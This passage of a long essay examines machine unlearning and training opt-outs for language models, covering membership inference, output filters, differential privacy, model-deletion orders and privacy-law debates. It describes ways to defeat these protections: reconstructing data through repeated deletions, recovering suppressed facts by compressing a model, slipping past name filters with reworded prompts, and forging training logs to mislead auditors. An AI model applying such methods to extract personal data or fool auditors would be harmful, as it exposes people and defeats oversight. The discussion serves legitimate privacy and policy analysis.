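A median always reveals somebody's value, so this example might show only that medians are bad for privacy. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a statistic that a company could publish once, with random noise added, and still protect everyone strongly. In a simplified version, the database is a list of IDs, and the statistic counts the IDs whose number of copies leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has planted many copies of every possible ID, using a multiple of three each time. He deletes two copies of Ana's ID, so his remaining copies leave a remainder of 1. If her own record is in the list, the remainder becomes 2 and the count rises by one. He then deletes a third copy to reset the count and moves on to somebody else. The noise hides one person's effect on the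 count, but he can test large groups in the same way and combine the results.

In the strongest version of the attack, someone who controls only a few records can reconstruct nearly the whole dataset if the company updates its results after every deletion as if it had retrained perfectly. The proof covers every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies, including that of Bourtoule and colleagues.

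The result is a mathematical proof about a contrived statistic, and nobody has shown such an attack on a chatbot. An attacker would also need to see a new version of the model after each request, so a developer that updates its model every few months would reveal much less. Still, the proof undermines the assumption that imitating a retrained model protects everybody. Cohen and colleagues propose instead that a series of deletions must reveal nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original model and the deleted records already did. They show that some existing methods meet this rule.

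### Removing data and suppressing answers

Some developers respond to a withdrawal by stopping the chatbot from giving certain answers. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is a different goal from removing data, and that policymakers conflate the two. Developers remove data by training the model without the records, whereas suppression limits what the model outputs. On this view, gradient ascent and RMU are methods of suppression even though they change the weights, because they do not guarantee that the data no longer influences the model. The recovery experiments support that classification.

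Achieving one goal does not guarantee the other. If a developer suppresses Ana's number, it may remain in the weights, and a new prompt or a compressed copy of the model may bring it back. If the developer retrains without her records, the model may still produce information about her. Bogen and colleagues describe a model trained on data from many people who resemble the person whose data was removed. When a user enters public details about her, such as her age and address, the model infers her health. In Ana's case, the chatbot could infer that she has diabetes even though nothing she wrote is in the training data.

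They also mention a deleted telephone number, which a retrained model might generate from its general knowledge of telephone numbers. That example is weaker, because a model is very unlikely to guess all the digits. The health example matters more, because a good guess about an illness may harm Ana as much as a memorised fact, and deleting her own records cannot prevent the guess.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever fully satisfy the law, and ask judges and legislators to set reasonable expectations for companies' best efforts. They think suppression would probably not be enough under a statute that requires a company to remove a record from the training data, but it may sometimes be enough under one that limits what people can find out.

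Defenders of approximate unlearning argue first from practicality. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* describes the field as looking for a middle ground between retraining, which is compliant but impractical, and doing nothing, which may be illegal. Newatia and colleagues argue that lawmakers cannot demand something technically infeasible, but they also want better methods that would make stricter deadlines possible. Certified unlearning can also be defended on principle, because if nobody can distinguish the adjusted model from a retrained one, except with a small and known probability, Ana has nearly all the protection that retraining would give her. Even Deeb and Roger, whose results are the most damaging to approximate unlearning, accept that safety may not strictly require complete removal, and that making information hard enough to reach could be sufficient.

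This argument is sound where the guarantee exists, which for now is mainly in simpler models. For chatbots, the defenders need to show that the remaining information is hard to reach, which depends on who holds the weights. The European Data Protection Board asks whether anyone is reasonably likely to obtain personal data from a model. If a developer keeps its weights private and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders cannot retrain or compress the model, so approximate unlearning has a fair chance of passing that test. If anyone can download the weights, a method that 4-bit compression reverses should fail, because compressing a model is a normal way to use it.

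### Testing whether a record was in the training data

After any of these procedures, Ana has to trust the company's claim that it removed her data. The main way to check from outside is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on, so if the loss on Ana's message is unusually low, the model may have trained on it.

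It is hard to tell whether a loss is unusually low, because a predictable sentence has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Stronger tests therefore use reference models. The tester trains many models on similar data, some with Ana's message and some without it, and records the loss each gives the message. Suppose the models that trained on it give losses around 2.0, and the others give losses around 2.3. A loss of 2.05 from the company's model suggests that it trained on the message. A loss of 2.15 is midway between the two groups, so it isn't evidence either way. In practice, the two groups' losses overlap heavily.

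Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest available tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. They applied it to language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens. The test worked better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An AUC of 0.7 means that, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test ranks them correctly seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. Less computationally demanding tests that avoid training reference models have done little better than guessing.

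A regulator could not fairly penalise a company on such evidence about one message. Larger models are also harder to test, because few people outside the major developers could afford the reference models. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that a passage which appears once among billions leaves a faint signal, and that near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the data. If the model was trained on a website's paraphrase of the newspaper's article about Ana, it may contain everything the article revealed, even though a test could correctly find that the original wording was never in the data.

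Ana's chats are a better case. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that membership inference is much more effective on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones. It also describes tests that examine a collection of records instead of a single text. Ana could submit several hundred messages together, and many weak signals that agree are stronger evidence than one.

### Why the weights cannot prove removal

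A company that claims to have unlearned Ana's data needs to prove that the data is absent. Membership inference is designed to show that data is present, and it cannot prove absence because it often misses data that is there. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, divides the available methods into checks of a model's answers and checks of its parameters, and both kinds have serious gaps.

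Because the company under investigation supplies the answers, it can recognise the prompts an auditor is likely to try and alter its replies to them without changing the model. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) concludes that the field still lacks a check that is both accurate and widely applicable. It proposes examining the model's internal activations, which are harder to disguise than final answers. Ordinary updates change activations too, so the auditor would also have to show that a change results from deleting the particular records. This would require access that no member of the public has.

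*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that inspecting a model's weights cannot establish whether a particular record was used in training. Each training step moves the weights by the average slope over a batch of records, and different batches can have the same average. Suppose that, for some weight, Ana's message has a slope of 0.3 and the other message in its batch has a slope of 0.1. The average is 0.2, so two other messages with slopes of 0.2 each would move the weight by the same amount. A developer could therefore end up with the same weights whether or not it had used Ana's message.

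A dishonest developer can exploit this. Suppose a regulator asks for the training log, which lists the batches and the weights after each step. The developer finds every step that used Ana's message, searches its data for other records that change the weights in nearly the same way, and writes those into the log instead. The regulator repeats the steps and gets nearly the same weights, which it must accept because different computers give slightly different results. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and carried it out on standard models and datasets. The developer can then claim that it has unlearned her data, though the model is unchanged.

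The experiments predate modern chatbots, and for a model with billions of weights, it may be much harder to find substitute records whose effect on the weights matches closely enough. Unusual text should also be harder to replace. Many messages resemble "We open at nine", but few records other than copies of Ana's telephone number would push the weights towards the same seven digits. If the developer can easily replace her message, the model probably learned little from it that was specific to her. The legal problem remains, because the company still uses a model trained on data it promised to remove, while the log appears to prove that the model was trained without it.

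*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's output would stay nearly the same if some of its training examples came from the deleted data. This is meant to avoid comparison with a retrained model, which the auditor usually does not have. This check can be easier than that comparison, but the auditor still has to know which model the company actually runs.

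Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can prove only how it carried out the removal. It must use a procedure that removes data by design, such as retraining without the records, and give an auditor evidence that it followed the procedure. They suggest verifiable computation, a cryptographic method by which a computer proves that it ran a particular program on particular data. An auditor could then confirm that the training dataset excluded Ana's messages without having to infer this from the model. Until such proofs are practical for large training runs, the auditor needs access to the company's datasets and training systems during the removal.

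## Other ways to honour a withdrawal after training

Retraining a large model for one person is rarely affordable, and nobody can tell from the weights alone whether a cheaper method has removed the influence of that person's data. When someone withdraws, a developer can instead block certain answers, leave their data out of the next version or delete the model. It can also build the model from removable parts or limit how much any one text can influence it, but only if it chooses to do so before training.

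### Blocking answers

An output filter checks the text a model produces and blocks anything that matches a list or rule. It does not change the model's weights, so a filter that blocks Ana's telephone number protects her only where the model is run with that filter.

In late 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to print certain names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six, and reports that OpenAI apparently answered one person's deletion request by blocking his name. Another blocked name was Brian Hood's, an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented damaging claims. OpenAI declined to discuss individual cases. It told reporters that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and that a tool had flagged one of the names, David Mayer, by mistake, according to the Deccan Herald.

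Names are imprecise filters. The block stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone called David Mayer, including a professor who had died. If OpenAI blocked Ana's full name, ChatGPT could not discuss a novelist who shares it, but a user who asked who owns a particular bakery in Fresno might still get Ana's address. The block also covered only the consumer apps. Willison (2024) noted in *3rd December 2024* that it did not affect OpenAI's API, through which other companies build the same models into their own products.

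A filter can instead block a type of sensitive information. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, prefers general rules against generating personal data to lists of blocked items. A rule against giving out private home addresses protects people who never knew they could complain, and the developer doesn't have to keep a list of people who complained. The rule will sometimes block harmless answers, such as the address of a shop that someone runs from home.

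Filters can also block false claims that removing data may not prevent. In March 2025 noyb complained that ChatGPT had falsely named a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children. Ireland's regulator is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*. ChatGPT made the crime up, so there may be no record of it to delete, but a filter could block the claim.

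When a company keeps its weights private, every user has to go through its filter, so a good filter gives Ana substantial protection against strangers. A determined user might still get around it by asking for her number in French words or in reverse order. CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* also says companies should tell people when they cannot erase data stored in a model, so Ana should at least learn that her data is still there.

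### Filters for models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot make anyone use a filter. Apertus, for example, is a family of open language models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Under its original use policy, quoted in a forum thread titled *Apertus*, the developer would regularly publish a file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests it had received, which users could apply as an output filter.

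A hash is a code that software computes from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same code, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code. A user's software would hash each telephone number in the model's answer and remove any number whose hash is in the file. The file would not display Ana's number.

This works less well for short pieces of data, such as phone numbers. Only ten million seven-digit numbers can follow Fresno's area code, so a laptop could hash all of them and see which hashes appear in the file. Unless the developer chose a deliberately slow hash function, the file could reveal the numbers that people had asked the developer to remove. Exact matching also misses small changes, such as a number written out in words.

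Swiss AI has not yet published such a filter. The information page for the first release, *Apertus 70B 2509*, advised users to download a filter every six months but noted that none was available. The page for a 2026 version, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, still offers none.

A published filter would have helped mainly with companies that want to obey the law. The use policy treats each company as an independent controller, meaning it is responsible under data protection law for the personal data it processes. A hospital that runs Apertus therefore has a reason to install the filter, but Ana's former colleague, who runs the model at home to find her address, does not. The licence also lets people pass the weights on, so he could get them from someone else without seeing the policy.

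### Leaving data out of the next model

Swiss AI now says it will try to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on its training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year, instead of using an output filter. It urges users to download the new version every six months. This is close to what CNIL recommends. According to PPC Land, the regulator accepts periodic retraining, which lets a developer handle many requests at once, and says developers must give users the updated versions. Developers may also contractually require users to run only regularly updated versions.

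How long Ana waits depends on two periods. One is the interval between releases. The other is the lead time, which runs from the developer's last check of its refusal list to the release of the model. If she refuses just before a check, she waits only for the lead time. If she refuses just after it, she waits for the lead time plus a whole interval. On average,

wait = lead time + half the interval between releases

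Apertus first came out in September 2025, and version 1.5 followed about ten months later, on 14 July 2026 (Swiss National AI Institute, 2026). Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also open models, came out about nine months apart in 2024 and 2025. The table assumes a lead time of three months.

| Interval between releases | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months, as Swiss AI promises | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
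| 10 months, as between the first two Apertus versions | 3 months | 8 months | 13 months |

The lead time can be much longer. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a knowledge cut-off of September 2024. If a developer stopped checking refusals when it stopped collecting text, a person could wait most of a year even for a model already in development. A developer that promises to leave Ana out of its next model will therefore often miss the GDPR's deadline of one to three months.

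A new version may also retain what the old one learned. Swiss AI made Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train the first version. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 added 2 trillion. If the newspaper page about Ana was in the first 15 trillion, dropping it from the last 2 trillion keeps the model from training on it again but does not undo the earlier training. Later training may weaken what the model remembers but may not erase it. A commercial developer may release several versions a year, and a new version number does not show whether that version was trained from scratch.

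Careful preparation can reduce what there is to inherit. For the first Apertus models, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) applied websites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to pages that crawlers had collected years before. If Ana's newspaper began blocking AI crawlers in 2024, this would have excluded its older articles too. The team also trained with the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when calculating the loss. The model isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it tends to depart from the original text when reproducing a passage. It did not reproduce text word for word even after seeing it 128 times, but it could still learn a fact about Ana that several pages stated in different words.

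The old version of a model usually remains available. The first Apertus weights are still online, along with copies saved at intermediate points in training. The contract CNIL suggests could bind a company that licenses a model, but not everyone who has downloaded one.

Companies that keep their weights private can stop offering an old model, and regularly do, but they don't necessarily delete it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If one of those models contains Ana's data, withdrawing it from service protects her from its users, but the company still has her data. In the European Data Protection Board's view, she could still object to the company storing it.

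### Models with removable parts

A developer can keep different owners' data in different parts of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way in *FlexOlmo*, using a common design called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains several alternative modules, called experts, and a router chooses which of them handle each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, so everyone's data affects all of them.

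Shi and colleagues first trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner then took a copy, froze the public part and used its own computers to train one new expert on its own data. Each owner handed over only the finished expert and a small set of router weights, and the team joined all the experts into one model. Because the public part stayed frozen, each owner's data shaped only its own expert and router weights. Deleting those removes the data's influence without retraining.

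The experiment used seven datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private collections. On 31 tasks, the public model alone averaged 42.4 points, the best existing method of joining separately trained models 47.6, and the combined model 52.4. Keeping the data separate lowered performance modestly in a smaller experiment with four experts, where FlexOlmo scored 47.8 and a model trained on all the data together, with about twice the computing, scored 51.5. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

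An optional last step weakens the guarantee. It improves the router by training it on public text that resembles each owner's private data. The team chooses that text with a classifier trained on the private data, so the private data slightly and indirectly affects the shared router. Strict removal would mean repeating that step without the departing owner.

While an expert is still in the model, it can also leak its training data. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 documents that the mathematics expert had trained on, giving the model 32 tokens of each and allowing ten attempts. They recovered 1.6% from a model trained directly on the mathematics data and 0.7% from FlexOlmo. A public model not trained on the data reproduced 0.1%, presumably by predicting the text. Anyone who has already downloaded the expert can keep it after the owner withdraws.

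This design suits organisations much better than individuals. Each owner trained its expert on 50 billion tokens. If Ana wrote 1,000 words a day for 50 years, she would produce about 24 million tokens, so it would take some 2,000 people like her to write enough text to train one expert. Each expert also adds roughly 4 billion weights, so a chatbot with a million users could not store a separate expert for each user.

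The social network could train a single expert on all its users' posts. Ana could not remove that expert herself, but the network could retrain it without her posts and without changing the rest of the model. An expert trained on 50 billion tokens uses about a twentieth as much text as the public model. If the newspaper supplied its archive through an expert and later ended the arrangement, removing that expert would also remove the page about Ana. But the newspaper would make that decision, and the frozen part of the model might still have been trained on a copy of the page from the public web.

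### Limiting the influence of every text

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. The developer applies it to everyone's data during training, before anyone withdraws. Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a particular record. For any set of possible models,

chance that training with the record gives a model in the set ≤ e^ε × chance that training without it does + δ

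and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, give the stricter form, in which δ is zero. The formula resembles the one for certified unlearning, but it compares training with and without a record, so it requires no action when a person withdraws.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At zero, no record has any effect and the model learns nothing. At 2, any outcome can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely with the record as without it, apart from the small allowance δ. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular message of Ana's was in the training data. Studying the model should not raise his confidence above about 88%, because odds of 1 to 1 can become at most 7.4 to 1. If he started at 1%, his confidence should not rise above about 7%.

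The training program calculates the slope of the loss separately for each record and shrinks any slope that exceeds a fixed size, so that no record can push the weights very far. It then adds random noise to the total before changing the weights. The noise also hides useful patterns, so the developer needs very large batches to make them stand out.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Training took 100,000 steps, each using roughly 518,000 text sequences. The table compares VaultGemma with a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

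| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy of text about AI (%) | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as good as ordinary models from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates the quality lost to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe, without Gemma 3's later improvements. The loss is still large, especially in factual knowledge, because limiting the influence of each text makes it hard for a model to learn facts that appear in only a few places.

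### Why protecting each text does not protect each person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). If information about Ana appears in several sequences, her protection weakens quickly. In the worst case, the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε) for *k* sequences, and δ also grows.

| Sequences about Ana | Largest factor, with ε = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 55 |
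| 5 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 485 million |

With two sequences, the person who began with an even guess could become 98% sure. With ten, the guarantee is useless. These are upper limits, and the real leakage may be much smaller, but the guarantee no longer rules out a large leak. Google's data preparation could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

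Tests confirm that VaultGemma is more likely to reproduce repeated text. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million sampled training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, reports a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice the size and which Google trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

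Diwan and colleagues could not check whether those passages were in Google's data. But one completion was the second half of a long hash code, which a model could not plausibly have guessed. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which does not cover text that appears many times. This matters for Ana because a newspaper page copied across many websites is that kind of text.

A developer can treat all of one user's text as a single record. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this user-level protection as widely used in industry and perhaps the most meaningful choice. It works well for Ana's chats, because the chatbot's maker knows which account they came from, but not for web pages, which rarely label every person they mention. It also fails if other users' text contains the same secret. If Ana's sister discusses Ana's diabetes in her own chats, her text counts as a separate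 user's. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) finds that related texts make it hard to calculate how much protection a language model really gives.

A company could apply user-level protection only when it fine-tunes on chats, which would cost less than using it throughout training. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal data in pretraining. Protecting only the fine-tuning stage would still be a real improvement for Ana's chats.

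Differential privacy protects Ana against exposure without requiring her to do anything, and a low ε for each person could help a developer show that its model is anonymous. But differential privacy does not help her if she objects to the company building a product from her posts, because the company still uses them.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues use differential privacy to handle withdrawals. The developer first trains a base model on a protected version of the data, then fine-tunes it on the original data to restore its quality. When someone withdraws, the developer fine-tunes the base model again without that person's records, which then influence the model only through the protected data. The team argues that this satisfies deletion law because anonymised data is no longer personal. That argument depends on protection strong enough to make the data anonymous. The team tested the method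 on tables and images, so its value for chatbots is unproven.

### Ordering a company to delete the model

Deleting the whole model removes everything the developer's copy learned from Ana's data, including data that nobody could find. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required this in several settlements.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo storage app (2021) | It misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts | Those photos, and face recognition models built with users' photos |
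| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Their weight-loss app collected children's data without parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Ring, a maker of home cameras (2023) | It let staff view customers' private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
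| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain (2023) | Its face recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images, and models and algorithms derived from them |
| Avast, a security software company (2024) | It sold browsing data after promising to protect users' privacy | Browsing data it had passed to a subsidiary, and algorithms derived from that data |

A company that only pays a fine can keep a model worth more than the fine. Orders to delete the model take away what the company gained from the violation, though it can train a replacement on lawfully obtained data. The models in these cases were built for particular tasks, and deleting a general chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would be a much bigger step.

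European regulators have similar powers. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board said that regulators dealing with unlawful training may fine the company, temporarily restrict processing or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. The measure must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer could remedy the violation in another way, such as by retraining.

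Ireland's case against X over its Grok chatbot had a milder result. On 4 September 2024 X made permanent its August undertaking not to train on the disputed European posts. The High Court case ended, and Grok stayed in service. In April 2025 the regulator, the Data Protection Commission, opened an inquiry into whether X had trained Grok lawfully on Europeans' posts. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reported recent discussions with several global technology companies about AI agents and related model training.

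These remedies respond to unlawful collection or use, so they are poorly suited to cases where someone consents and later withdraws. If Ana consents in April and withdraws in June, the April training remains lawful, and a company that was truthful with her about it has gained nothing improperly. Requiring the company to delete the model would penalise it for relying on her permission.

Deleting the model would also be out of proportion to one person's request. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in a thousand withdraws each year, the company receives about 270 withdrawals a day. It could not offer a model at all if each withdrawal required deleting it. Ana also cannot demand deletion of the model as easily as she can click an opt-out link, because only a regulator or a court can order it.

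A regulator can still order deletion if a company ignores a withdrawal. Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them, and this was part of the case against it. If Ana turned training off in June and the company fine-tuned a model on her July chats, a regulator could treat the training as deceptive or unlawful and require the company to delete that model. The risk of such an order gives developers a strong reason to check their refusal lists before each training run, but only if regulators can obtain evidence of which data the run used.

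## Whether individual choice is the right instrument

Only a regulator or a court can order a company to delete a model, whereas a training opt-out leaves the decision to each person. Scholars of privacy law disagree about how much such individual decisions can achieve. The case for an opt-out rests on four premises:

1. People have an interest in how companies use data about them.
2. Refusing training protects that interest.
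3. Ordinary people can exercise the refusal.
4. Its costs to developers and the public are acceptable.

Few critics deny that people have such an interest. They disagree about what it is, and the answer affects how strong the other premises are.

### Control or safety

One tradition treats privacy as control. In 1967 the legal scholar Alan Westin defined it as people's claim "to determine for themselves when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. Solove and Hartzog (2024), in *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy*, trace most modern privacy laws, including the rights in the GDPR, to this idea. They favour another tradition, in which privacy serves social goods such as democracy and creativity. On this view, the law should restrain organisations directly instead of giving individuals the means to do so.

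Ordinary people also mean different things by privacy. CERRE argues that surveys lump together dislike of targeted advertising, fear of data breaches and the wish for free services. It suggests using individual choice to address preferences about marketing, and security duties to address fear of breaches, because those duties work whether or not anyone makes a decision.

Training raises a similar distinction. Ana may fear that a stranger will get her telephone number out of a chatbot, or she may object to a company building a product from her holiday posts, even if nobody learns anything about her from it. Few of the German Meta users in noyb's poll wanted the company to train on their data, but the poll does not show which of these concerns the rest had. An opt-out directly addresses the objection to the product, but it is only one way to address the fear of exposure.

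### How little one refusal changes

Suppose Ana has typed 50,000 tokens into a chatbot over the years, or roughly 37,000 words, and the developer trains its next model on 15 trillion tokens. Her share is

50,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 300 million

A model trained without her chats would answer almost every question in the same way.

The problem remains even if many people refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, point out that one person's refusal matters less as the people who agree come closer to being a representative sample. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users mention a health problem, and the developer wants to estimate that share from the *n* users who allow it. The usual margin of error is

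1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ *n*)

With a million users, this is about 0.09 percentage points. If nine in ten refuse, it rises to only 0.28 points, assuming the people who refuse resemble those who stay.

This is a good argument against expecting an opt-out to change what companies can learn about people in general, but it does not show that refusing is pointless for Ana. A model can memorise a telephone number, which is only a few tokens long. If her chats are the only place where she has mentioned her diagnosis, a model trained without them cannot memorise it.

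Defenders of control add that refusal can matter even when no harm follows. If a lodger reads Ana's diary, tells nobody and soon forgets it, most people would still say he has wronged her. Kaminski (2022), in *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, defends individual rights partly because they express the ideas of dignity and autonomy that underlie privacy rights around the world. On that view, Ana's refusal succeeds as soon as the company leaves out her posts, however large the rest of the dataset is.

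The diary comparison is imperfect because training can happen without anyone reading her text. The argument from control also needs a limit. If control matters regardless of the effect, it is hard to explain why Ana may refuse chatbot training but not a shop's count of how many umbrellas it sold last week. A defender could limit the opt-out right to words and pictures people made themselves, or to uses unrelated to the service they signed up for. Either limit would cover the social network's use of Ana's posts, but neither would obviously cover the shop's use of its records of her purchases.

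### What other people's data reveals

Ana's refusal applies to data she supplied, but a company can also learn about her from other people. *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (Solove, 2023) distinguishes shared data, such as a party photograph of several guests, from interrelated data, which lets a company infer things about someone the data doesn't mention.

The retailer Target made such inferences in a well-known case. According to Barocas and Nissenbaum, its analysts studied the purchases of customers who had joined its baby shower registry, found their distinctive shopping habits and looked for the same habits in other customers' records. Target could then identify a customer as probably pregnant even if she had not joined the registry. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose information determines what companies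 can infer about everyone else.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) argues that privacy law concentrates on the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data. Data also creates "horizontal" relations between people who share some feature, and much of its commercial value comes from these.

In Viljoen's example, police use a tattoo recognition tool to look for gang members and detain a man called Ben because his tattoo matches Adam's. If the tool uses a photograph of Adam's tattoo taken in prison, Adam would probably refuse this use if he could, and his refusal would also protect Ben. But if Adam has left the gang, regrets joining it and posts the picture online to help identify members, the company uses the picture as he intended, and the police still detain Ben. Adam's right to refuse does not protect Ben in this second case, even though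 Ben has the most to lose.

Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should govern data about whole populations, because no individual can speak for everyone the data affects. This is a serious objection to relying on opt-outs for systems that classify people. If an insurer trains a model to predict diabetes from shopping habits, the model can still score a customer who kept her purchase history out of the training data. The objection is weaker when the risk is that a chatbot will repeat something a user told it, because the user's own opt-out addresses that risk.

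Viljoen also accepts that some interests belong to individuals, including an interest in not being singled out or reidentified by processing meant to show trends in a population. A chatbot that outputs Ana's telephone number singles her out in this way, so a relational theory allows an individual right against such disclosure.

In other cases, the theory would take choice away. Viljoen thinks that publicly providing goods such as health care and clean water will require some compulsory data collection, and that this is legitimate if citizens decide on it democratically. A public hospital could then train a model on everyone's records, including those of patients who object. Someone who supports opt-outs because they give each person a veto would have to reject that conclusion.

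Individual rights also work poorly when two people have claims over the same fact. Solove uses the board game Clue, in which players find a murderer by eliminating the other suspects. He imagines a company that has marked Colonel Mustard as guilty and everyone else as innocent. If Mustard has his record deleted, the other records still reveal his guilt. If the company also deletes the findings that the others are innocent, they become suspects again. Ana faces a milder version of this conflict when her sister wants to contribute her own posts, which describe Ana's divorce, to a model. A rule that lets each person decide about her own data does not settle whose choice should prevail.

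### Whether people can manage the choice

Solove has criticised this reliance on individual decisions since *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). He argues that too many organisations hold people's data for anyone to deal with each one, and that harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed trivial when the person gave them away. In his 2023 article he compares giving people privacy rights to sending them to fight an army with a dagger. He cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every relevant privacy notice would take more than 200 hours a year.

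Psychological research suggests that simplifying the choices would not be enough. CERRE reviews experiments in which people gave too little weight to distant risks and changed their answers when researchers reworded the same options. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found that people who felt more in control of their data disclosed more of it. After switching off training, Ana might likewise tell the chatbot things she would otherwise have kept to herself, even though the company still stores her chats and may train on those its safety systems flag.

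Solove and Hartzog add that rights can shift blame. If Ana never finds the setting, the company can say she had her chance, and she may agree. Ari Ezra Waldman argues in *Privacy's Rights Trap* that individual rights lead people to treat privacy as their own job instead of a company's duty, and that they crowd out structural reform. His warning fits California's rulemaking only partly, because the individual right did not displace the structural rule there. The privacy agency dropped its training opt-out and weakened its risk assessments in the same revision.

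Part of this critique applies less to training than to advertising. Ana uses a handful of chatbots and social networks, not thousands of trackers. If she wants to refuse every time, she also does not need to predict what a model will do with her data, and a browser signal could refuse for her. But if she said yes, her decision would still be poorly informed, because nobody can tell her what a model will retain or who will use it. For the newspaper page, the burden is as heavy as Solove describes, since she does not know which developers have copied it.

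Defenders of individual rights mainly reply that these rights do more than help the people who use them. Kaminski agrees that they are not sufficient but considers them necessary. On the law blog Balkinization (2024), she points out that an individual's claim can bring a case before a court that takes privacy seriously, such as the EU's Court of Justice, which interprets data protection as a fundamental right. Lawsuits can also reveal facts when regulators have grown too close to the companies they supervise. Solove's own account of privacy law includes an example, the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling that people could demand that search engines leave out certain results about them. That ruling now protects people who have never sued anyone.

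Solove accepts a limited version of this. He wants rights to remain part of privacy law and says that handling people's requests forces companies to understand what data they hold. A training opt-out would have the same effect, because a developer that must remove Ana's chats has to know which datasets contain them. But the benefit depends on enforcement, and Californians cannot sue a company that ignores their opt-out. Kaminski's argument therefore supports a right to refuse that people can enforce in court, as the Illinois bill proposes, much more strongly than a setting that a company offers voluntarily.

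### What refusals cost everyone else

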